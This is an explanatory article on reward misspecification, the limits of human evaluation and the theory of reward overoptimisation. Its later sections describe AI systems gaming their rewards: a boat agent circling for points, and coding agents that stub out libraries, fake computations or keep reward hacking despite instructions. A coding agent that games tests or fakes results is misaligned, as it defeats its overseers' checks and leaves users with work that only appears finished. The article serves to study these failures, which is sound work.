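# Reward misspecification and the limits of human evaluation as sources of AI misalignment

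## How a training reward stands in for what people want

Reward misspecification and the limits of human evaluation are two reasons why an AI system can learn to do something other than what people want. Both arise in systems that learn from a reward, a number that a training program assigns to the system's behaviour. A reward is misspecified when it differs from the judgment people would reach if they inspected the behaviour carefully. Human evaluation reaches its limits when even that careful judgment is wrong. Much of the early discussion concerned simulated robots and video games, but developers now train the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants in the same general way.

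### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step, the system receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward. The training algorithm adjusts the system so that it collects more reward over time. The policy is the rule the system uses to turn observations into actions, and is now usually a large neural network. For a robot, the observation may be a camera image and the action a movement of the arm. For a language model, the observation is the user's prompt and the action is the reply, and the model typically receives a single reward at the end for the whole reply.

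A reward carries little information about the answer it scores. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training a reasoning model that wrote 16 answers to each question. The algorithm subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. It then made answers above the average more probable and answers below it less probable, with a small penalty for drifting away from a reference model. An answer that earned its reward by luck or by a trick therefore counted for as much as one that earned the same reward by sound reasoning.

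Reinforcement learning is also limited because it works by trial and error, so it can only reward good answers that the model produces during training. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tie its success to whether the model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability before training starts. Presumably, a loophole in the reward likewise does no harm until the model happens to exploit it, after which training makes the model exploit it more often.

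In this calculation, the algorithm uses only a proxy reward, a score that someone has to supply. The score stands in for the true objective, which is what the designers or users actually want.

### Where the reward comes from

Traditionally, the reward comes from a formula that a designer writes. In a video game, it may simply be the score. In the simulated robot tasks that *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used as benchmarks, it was a function of distances, positions and velocities. A formula spares people from judging every attempt, which matters when a system needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice.

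Most of what people want has no obvious formula, however. Christiano and colleagues gave the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation would often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward given only for final success may come too rarely to learn from, so designers add smaller rewards for behaviour that usually accompanies success. Some systems then collect the smaller rewards and never finish the task.

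Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) removes the need to write the goal down. People only have to recognise good behaviour, even if they cannot define or demonstrate it. In the 2017 experiments, contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair, which took three to five seconds on average. The system needed feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with the environment. About an hour of one person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

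*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy. The best-known early application to a general-purpose language model is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its GPT-3 model and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

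1. **Feedback.** OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. For some 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt from best to worst.
2. **Reward model.** The researchers then trained a second network to predict these human verdicts. It takes a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number, r. Training adjusts the network so that the difference between two numbers predicts which reply a person would prefer:

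   P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings likewise predicts who will win.
3. **Policy optimisation.** The policy writes replies to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the scores. No person judges these replies. A penalty grows as the policy moves away from its starting model, to limit over-optimisation of the reward model.

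Ouyang and colleagues count the steps differently. Their first step trains the model on replies that the contractors wrote, and their second includes both collecting the rankings and training the reward model.

A reward model trained this way learns the judgement of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure aligns the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to infer what someone else had wanted. The researchers asked the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests, because those were what the researchers said they really cared about. The developers therefore knew of one difference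 between the training standard and their own goal, and documented it.

Verifiable rewards replace human judgment with a program that checks the output, for instance by running a test suite on code or comparing a number with an answer key. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly released family of language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The method kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a function that returned 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For school mathematics problems, the function extracted the final number from the reply and checked whether it matched the answer. For instructions that set constraints such as length or format, each type of constraint had its own checking program.

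Checkers are attractive, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), because they remove both the subjectivity of human preferences and the cost of collecting them. DeepSeek's researchers had another reason to avoid learned reward models for reasoning tasks. They had found such models susceptible to reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while failing the true objective. When they trained the policy with only rule-based rewards for correct answers and correct format, its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The accuracy reward depended only on the final answer, not on the reasoning that led to it.

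Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, so developers increasingly use AI graders, which can apply written criteria that a checking program could not. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria for judging a reply, such as correctness, completeness and safety. A grader scores the reply on each criterion, and the reward is commonly the weighted sum of those scores. The survey traces the approach to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which an AI system gave feedback guided by a fixed list of written principles. Rubrics address a weakness of ordinary reward models, which give each reply a single score that doesn't show why one reply beat another.

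According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), rule-based checkers and test cases are still adequate for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek has replaced the conventional reward model with a grader that reasons through a rubric. The same network writes the replies and grades them, and reinforcement learning improves it at both jobs with only a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust, but if the network cannot detect a mistake when writing, it may also miss it when grading. OpenAI has worked on its graders too, listing its grading during reinforcement learning among the areas of alignment improvement in its GPT-6 Astra model.

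A single training run can mix all of these sources. The last stage of training for *DeepSeek-R1* added together rule-based rewards for reasoning, learned reward models for general requests, and a hand-written formula that rewarded a higher share of words in the intended language. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 comparisons judged by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than by people. The company used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

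### The 2016 division

With all of these methods, the reward can differ from the true objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an influential early attempt to describe how, sorted accidents by where in the design process something goes wrong. Its running example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

In the first category, the designer has specified the wrong objective function, so even a perfect learner with unlimited data would do harm by maximising it. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no messes can close its eyes. If it is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, it can make new ones. A designer might notice that a robot usually uses more bleach when it cleans more successfully, and reward it for using bleach. The robot would then pour bleach down the drain. This illustrates Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes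 a target. Amodei and colleagues also put side effects in this category. A robot rewarded only for moving a box will knock over a vase in its path, because the objective doesn't include keeping the vase intact.

In the second category, the designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way of evaluating it, but the evaluation is too demanding to do often. The right measure of the robot's work in the office might be how happy the user would be with it after examining it in detail for a few hours. Nobody can do that for each of thousands of training attempts, so training relies on quicker checks, such as whether the user seems happy on walking in or whether any dirt is visible. Stray objects pose a similar difficulty. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and put aside mobile phones, and asking people whether they have lost anything would be a good check, but it could only be done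 occasionally. Amodei and colleagues called this the problem of scalable oversight.

Their account assumes that the expensive inspection would give the right answer if someone carried it out. Later work dropped that assumption. Casper and colleagues still describe scalable oversight as supervision under limited resources, and they regard mistakes caused by haste or inattention as fixable within RLHF. But they list it as a fundamental limitation that people judge difficult tasks badly even with perfect information and extended time. Scalable oversight now covers methods that let limited or weaker evaluators supervise systems whose work they could not judge unaided, including on hard-to-supervise tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong and not merely noisy.

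### Two parts of one gap

The difference between the two failures becomes exact with three quantities. For any output of the system, let R be the proxy reward it earns in training. Let J be the score that the available evaluators, with whatever tools they have, would give it after careful inspection. Let T be its true value, measured by what the designers or users actually want. Then

R − T = (R − J) + (J − T)

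The left side is how much the reward overrates the output. The first bracket on the right is reward misspecification, and the second is the limit of human evaluation.

Suppose a robot cleans a flat on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a camera-based reward gives it 9 out of 10 both times. On Monday the robot sweeps the dirt under a rug. The owner lifts the rug and gives the work a 4, which is its true value. On Tuesday the robot uses a polish that makes the floor gleam but slowly ruins the wood. The owner spends an afternoon inspecting every room and gives the work a 9, although its true value is again 4.

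| Output | R | J | T | R − J | J − T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt under the rug | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Harmful polish | 9 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

The training algorithm receives a 9 in both cases, so it reinforces both kinds of behaviour equally. A reward model that perfectly reproduced the owner's careful verdict would cut Monday's score to 4 and leave Tuesday's at 9.

The equation is an expository device, not a theorem from the literature. It adds and subtracts J, so it holds for any value of J, but it is useful only once we specify who the evaluators are, how long they have and what tools they can use. In RLHF, if a contractor labels an output in four seconds and would correct the label on a second look, the error belongs to the first bracket, because J is not that quick label. Subtraction also requires a common scale, which real reward models do not provide. Fitting them to comparisons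 fixes only the differences between scores, and Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves. The two brackets can also cancel. An output with R = 4, J = 9 and T = 4 has no overall error, even though each bracket contains an error of five points.

These definitions group cases differently from the 2016 division. The robot that closes its eyes falls under the first bracket, and so does the robot whose training relied on quick glances because long inspections cost too much. For the second robot, a long inspection would have given the right answer, so J equals T and the whole error lies between R and J. The second bracket is nonzero only when the long inspection also fails.

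Goal misgeneralisation is a third source of trouble, which the equation does not capture. The system learns an unintended goal even though every reward it received in training was correct. For example, a robot might train only in offices where every loose object on the floor is rubbish. It earns full marks for clearing the floor, and R, J and T agree on every attempt. Those rewards fit the goal of removing rubbish and the goal of removing loose objects equally well, and the difference appears only when the robot enters a home with toys on the carpet. The closest match in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is a third category, in which the objective is right but the training data are too few or poorly chosen. One of its examples is a robot that learns to use harsh cleaning materials on factory floors and then uses them in an office. More accurate scoring of the original attempts would help neither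 robot, since the scores were already right. Both needed practice in places where the intended and unintended goals call for different actions.

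## Reward misspecification: definition, kinds and formal results

A reward is misspecified when the training score R differs from J, the evaluators' careful verdict. Some differences are harmless, such as doubling every score, because the same policies still score highest. Problems start when R scores worse behaviour above better behaviour.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, therefore define misspecification as a proxy reward's failure to rank outputs as the true objective would. Their definition compares R with T instead of J, so it also covers cases where careful evaluators are wrong. Most formal work does the same, starting from a "true reward" that is correct by stipulation, and the resulting theorems hold whatever causes the proxy to differ from it.

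Misspecification is a flaw in the reward, and reward hacking is behaviour that exploits the flaw. The cleaning robot's camera-based reward is misspecified from the day the owner installs it, but hacking begins only when the robot starts sweeping dirt under the rug. A robot that never learns to do this may clean the flat well. The harm a flawed reward does therefore depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training or search selects for a high proxy reward.

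### Three kinds of misspecification

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) distinguish three kinds of misspecification, using road traffic as an example. In misweighting, the proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong weights. A city may want short commutes and gentle acceleration, which keeps emissions down, but give acceleration too little weight. In ontological misspecification, the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as measuring congestion by average vehicle speed instead of average commute time. In scope misspecification, the proxy covers too small an area. If a city monitors speeds only on highways because monitoring every road costs too much, it may push congestion onto local streets.

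Pan and colleagues built nine misspecified proxy rewards in four simulated environments to see when such flaws do damage. They trained each agent on a proxy and scored it on a separate true reward. The agents controlled some of the cars on a highway, gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, or set social distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. The main experiment varied the size of the agent's neural network, in some environments by a factor of 10,000.

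| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too little | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too little | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Health cost penalised too little | Misweighting | No |
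| COVID | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement given too little weight | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of them it fell suddenly. Pan and colleagues call these sudden drops phase transitions, because the agent's behaviour changes in kind once its capability passes a threshold. In one case, the agent controlled a car that had to join a highway from a ramp, and its reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, a change that would have been hard to predict from the smaller networks. Average speed went up because the highway cars greatly outnumbered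 the stopped one, but its passenger never got anywhere, and the average commute became much longer.

Besides size, training time and precision of control affected true reward. The Riverraid agent whose reward underweighted smooth movement gained both proxy and true reward early in training, but lost true reward when it trained for longer. In the traffic simulation, giving the agent finer control over acceleration lowered its true reward while its proxy reward stayed roughly constant.

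Pan and colleagues also found reward hacking where the proxy was correlated with the true reward. In most cases the correlation across runs of the same policy was positive, often strongly so, and it was negative only in the merging task with average speed as the proxy. A designer who confirms that a reward tracks quality on ordinary behaviour has therefore learned little about what will happen under heavy optimisation.

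The researchers built the flaws in deliberately, so the count of five in nine doesn't estimate how often real rewards fail. The choice of true reward is also debatable in the glucose task, where larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they judge it as a patient who wants the cheapest treatment would, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. Many doctors would prefer the proxy, so whether a reward is misspecified depends on whose careful judgment sets the standard.

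### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law, which goes back to a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart, covers any correlation that breaks down under optimisation. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that can cause the breakdown: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart needs only an imperfect correlation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates are probably better than average, but they are unlikely to be the best players. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of the effect when the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. If both have a mean of zero, then

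expected true reward = proxy reward × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, an output that scores 4 on the proxy has an expected true reward of 2. Selecting for higher proxy scores still raises the expected true reward.

That reassurance depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum when very large errors are more common. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's distribution, the proxy and the goal correlate negatively among the top proxy scores. The highest scores then come mostly from enormous errors, and selecting for them is counterproductive.

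In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves outside the range where the correlation held. Suppose longer answers were always better in the data used to train a reward model. The model learns to reward length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues saw this happen in other experiments with InstructGPT.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. The car on the ramp can also be read as an example. An uncongested road normally allows high speeds and short commutes, but holding a car back raises the average speed without clearing the road for everyone.

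Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this and warned that their results might no longer hold once models could. Wang and colleagues now list coding agents rewriting tests among the known forms of reward hacking.

### When no imperfect proxy is safe

These mechanisms explain how a proxy can fail. A designer might still hope to find a simplified reward that never fails, however hard the system optimises it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this hope precise. Let V_proxy and V_true be the total reward that a policy can expect under the proxy and under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

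V_proxy(π) < V_proxy(π′) and V_true(π) > V_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then looks like an improvement and is actually a loss. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the reward counts the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, the reward and the owner's values form an unhackable pair, because the kitchen can never outweigh a room that the reward counts. If the reward omits the bedroom too, the pair is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although it is worth half as much to the owner.

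Even the milder omission is unsafe when policies can act randomly. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing has an expected proxy reward of 0.5 and a true value of 0.5. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen has an expected proxy reward of 0 and a true value of 1. The proxy therefore ranks the first policy higher, although the second is better.

The main theorem generalises the problem to environments with finitely many states and actions, where rewards depend only on the current state and action. Over all policies, including random ones, a proxy and the true reward are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value.

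The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is linear in its visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Each policy is a point in the space of visit counts, and each reward is an arrow pointing towards higher value. If two arrows point in different directions, some small step raises value under one reward and lowers it under the other. Any set of policies that fills a volume in this space contains two policies that differ by such a step. The same argument applies to the set of policies within a fixed margin of the best proxy score and to the set of nearly deterministic policies, because both still fill a volume.

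For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of that proof by showing that the result fails if all the visit counts lie on a single line. It also extends the impossibility theorem to agents whose reward is right but whose model of the environment is wrong. Such an agent can rank a worse policy above a better one because it mispredicts what will happen. In that setting, a useful, unexploitable model is not guaranteed to exist even for a finite set of policies.

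The theorem is of little use for predicting what a training run will do. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", because a single reversed pair of policies makes a reward hackable, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to find either policy. They remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to learn to solve climate change, yet a dishwashing reward that ranks such a policy too low counts as hackable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise points out that a reward can be hackable whether the policy that training produces is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. The theorem does rule out a general guarantee of safety for an imperfect reward, so any guarantee has to come from limits on the policies or on the optimisation.

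Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) proposed a definition closer to practice, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the system before training. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy, which would leave people worse off than when they started. The definition excludes reversals between policies that nobody would use.

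### Leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study how much worse off people can become when the proxy is incomplete. In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes a person cares about, and more of any attribute is always better. Resources are limited, so eventually one attribute can rise only if another falls. A robot maximises a proxy that includes some but not all of the attributes.

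Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because diversity and well-being are harder to measure. True utility is the sum of all four attributes, and limited resources mean that the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100.

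Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero. The system starts with revenue and engagement at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 18. As it shifts resources towards the attributes the proxy counts, the total can rise to 20, with every attribute at 5. But the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The total is then about 14.1, which is worse than at the start.

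Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could still trade a little of that attribute for a higher proxy score. They also prove that optimisation eventually drives utility below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The second, which concerns the available trade-offs, is roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for the second condition to hold, since each further gain in revenue is worth less while the harm to well-being continues.

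The result concerns a robot that optimises a fixed reward to the limit. It doesn't establish how soon true utility falls, so a real training run might stop while true utility is still rising. Omitted and measured qualities also don't always compete. For example, code that passes more tests is often more useful in other ways. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the guaranteed loss disappears if the robot can keep the omitted attributes constant. Under further assumptions, people can also avoid the loss by updating the proxy often enough.

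### The overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues measured a rise and fall like the recommender's in language models. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT project, in place of human evaluators. They called this the gold reward model and treated its scores as the truth. With it they generated 100,000 comparisons, in which the preferred reply was always the one with the higher gold score. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons, and then optimised policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

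They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero when the policy gives every reply the same probability as before, and it grows as the policy favours replies that were originally rare. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

R_gold(d) = d(a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data, and the starting policy has a gold reward of zero. The a term represents the initial gain from optimisation and the b term the growing damage.

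With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold reward is 1 at d = 1, peaks at about 1.36 near d = 2.7, returns to zero near d = 7.4 and is about −1.5 at d = 10. Beyond d = 7.4, the policy is worse than it was before optimisation, although its proxy score may still be rising. In general, the gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), so the peak always comes at about 37% of the value of d at which the reward returns to zero.

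The formula is a fit to data, and Gao and colleagues note that it probably fails near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite. They found a different curve, d(a − bd), for best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b under reinforcement learning, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline after the peak mainly to extremal Goodhart, as the policy moves away from the kinds of replies the reward model was trained on. Regressional Goodhart alone could not explain the decline, because under their assumptions the gold reward would keep rising with the proxy.

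Policy size mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is in tension with the finding by Pan and colleagues that larger networks often exploited their rewards more. But Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, and both policies began as language models already trained to imitate good answers, so their result is weak evidence that capability is harmless in general.

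The curve also appears in methods that train a policy directly on preference data, with no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to these methods, measuring quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's replies to human-written ones. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

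In the original experiment, the gold model supplies both the careful verdict J and the true value T, so J − T is zero for every reply and the whole gap between the proxy reward and the true value is reward misspecification. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because real labels can also differ from what people intend. The experiment therefore shows that optimisation can ruin a policy even when the evaluator is never wrong.

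### Theory since 2025

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of methods whose strength depends on a single setting, the true reward either moves in one direction as the strength increases or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, the turning point is called the "hacking threshold". The theorem establishes the shape of the curve, but a developer who cannot measure the true reward still doesn't know where the threshold is.

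Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of at most K from its starting point, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

In their model, the true rewards of possible replies are independent draws from a normal distribution, and the policy has to pick a good one. M comparisons can involve at most 2M replies and give no information about the rest. The policy's expected reward therefore cannot exceed that of the best of 2M random draws, which improves very slowly as M grows. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √ln M only from about 2.5 to 3.6. The formula also implies that developers should let K grow only with the logarithm of M, because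 moving the policy further gains nothing and risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula fitted well, and clearly better than growth in proportion to M or its square root, but for the smallest proxies it was hardly distinguishable from growth in proportion to ln M. The gold model again stood in for people, so more data always meant more correct information, apart from random noise added in some runs. Extra comparisons from evaluators who share a mistaken belief would not help in the same way.

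Wang and colleagues recently proposed the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, which states that reducing complex human objectives to a simple score inevitably gives the same score to behaviours of different value. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one may both earn full marks, and optimisation then favours whichever is easier to produce. They offer the hypothesis as a unifying explanation and do not prove it.

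Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a related result about fixed rewards that judge outcomes alone. They imagine a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the sensor thresholds that trigger them, and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers could forbid these two tricks once they knew of them. The theorem concerns how much they would have to specify to rule out every such trick in advance. For a highly capable agent to stay above a chosen safety threshold,

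bits of information about the true reward ≥ D / p

Here D grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome, and p is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried. If p is tiny, most safe outcomes are out of reach in any given environment, so the reward has to identify a huge number of alternatives. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes and that there might be millions or billions of alternatives.

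Those figures are illustrations, and the theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Learning that one blackout is bad would then give no information about any other blackout, whereas reward models are useful because they generalise between similar cases. Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption by letting similar outcomes share a reward, but each group remains independent of the others. The requirement then stays very large only if a whole group is nearly as hard to reach as a single outcome. They argue that this condition is natural but do not measure whether it holds.

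They also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, very little information about the true reward is enough to construct a proxy that improves on the starting point, if the agent optimises it only weakly. This agrees with the early, rising part of the curve that Gao and colleagues measured. The law guarantees that a useful proxy and a suitable level of optimisation exist, but does not show designers how to recognise either without knowing the true reward.

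## Examples of gamed rewards, from game-playing agents to coding agents

### A boat race

The best-known example of a gamed reward comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The goal is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players earn points only by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company's researchers trained on the score, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than human players'.

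OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing ability, and the agent scored higher than people did. Nobody could tell from the score that the boat wasn't racing, but anyone who watched it could see that.

DeepMind (2020) classes the points for hitting targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, a smaller reward given on the way to the final goal. Designers can make a shaping reward safe by assigning a value to every position and rewarding only the change in value from one position to the next. Apart from the effect of discounting later rewards, a boat that returns to its starting point then gains nothing from the trip, and the best strategy is the same as without the shaping reward. The CoastRunners targets gave points again on every circuit, so circling became a better strategy than finishing the race.

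Language models can fall into similar loops without any training on the task. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave several models a text version of a tiny boat race, where stepping on arrow tiles earns reward and the intended behaviour is to complete laps. The prompt didn't mention this goal. In one 50-step run, GPT-5-mini moved on and off a single tile from step 37 to the end, even though it had written in its reasoning that it was oscillating.

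GPT-5-mini's loop is weaker evidence of gaming than it looks, because it was a poor strategy even for collecting the visible reward. GPT-5-mini earned an average of 9.4 points of that reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, earned 24.1. GPT-5-mini may have failed to find a better strategy. Misspecification showed more clearly when Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the visible rewards of such tasks. Training raised those rewards but did not improve the hidden safety scores, and sometimes made them worse.

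### The goblins

ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI used a special reward in training to encourage its playful style. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), that reward also favoured metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures, which nobody had intended.

OpenAI took months to find out why ChatGPT mentioned goblins so often. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and researchers checked it for verbal tics. One researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins and asked to include the word in the check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, but this didn't seem alarming. The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. Nerdy replies made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as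 many per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

The researchers then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the ones with goblins or gremlins higher.

Goblins also appeared in ordinary conversations, although OpenAI had applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt. During training, mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred beyond the Nerdy personality. Reusing the model's own replies as training examples could then strengthen the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the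 data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress the goblin mentions.

### Coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs programs on its own. Developers want working software, but the reward usually depends on passing tests. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 forum post, argues that older systems stumbled on exploits by trial and error, whereas recent models often reason about how someone will evaluate them and then cheat on purpose. In one OpenAI training run, an agent had to repair a code base until its tests passed. It replaced a library that was causing an error with a dummy version, then did the same to 19 other files. The Japanese company Sakana AI built an agent to speed up code for graphics chips. The agent's program did no calculation and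 instead reused memory where the original program had left the right answer. Sakana missed this, and independent researchers discovered it after the release.

Most measurements of such behaviour come from tests of finished models, where the score isn't used for training. They show what a model tends to do after training, but not how often its training rewarded cheating. Definitions of cheating also vary. NIST, the US standards agency, counts any solution that violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model couldn't have known it was breaking a rule, because the test then no longer measures what the evaluator meant it to.

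In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a much-discussed result on the effect of adding various instructions to a task, apparently one about speeding up a training script. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the figures.

| Instruction added to the task | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Stick to approaches that the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
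| A polite request not to cheat | 80% |
| The same request, worded as "reward hack" | 70% |
| The script will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

No instruction brought the rate below 70%. All the figures are multiples of five, which suggests small samples of perhaps 20 runs each, so the differences between the rows may be due to chance. The task also led to reward hacking unusually often. Across two of METR's larger test suites, OpenAI's o3 model tried to reward hack in only 1% to 2% of attempts.

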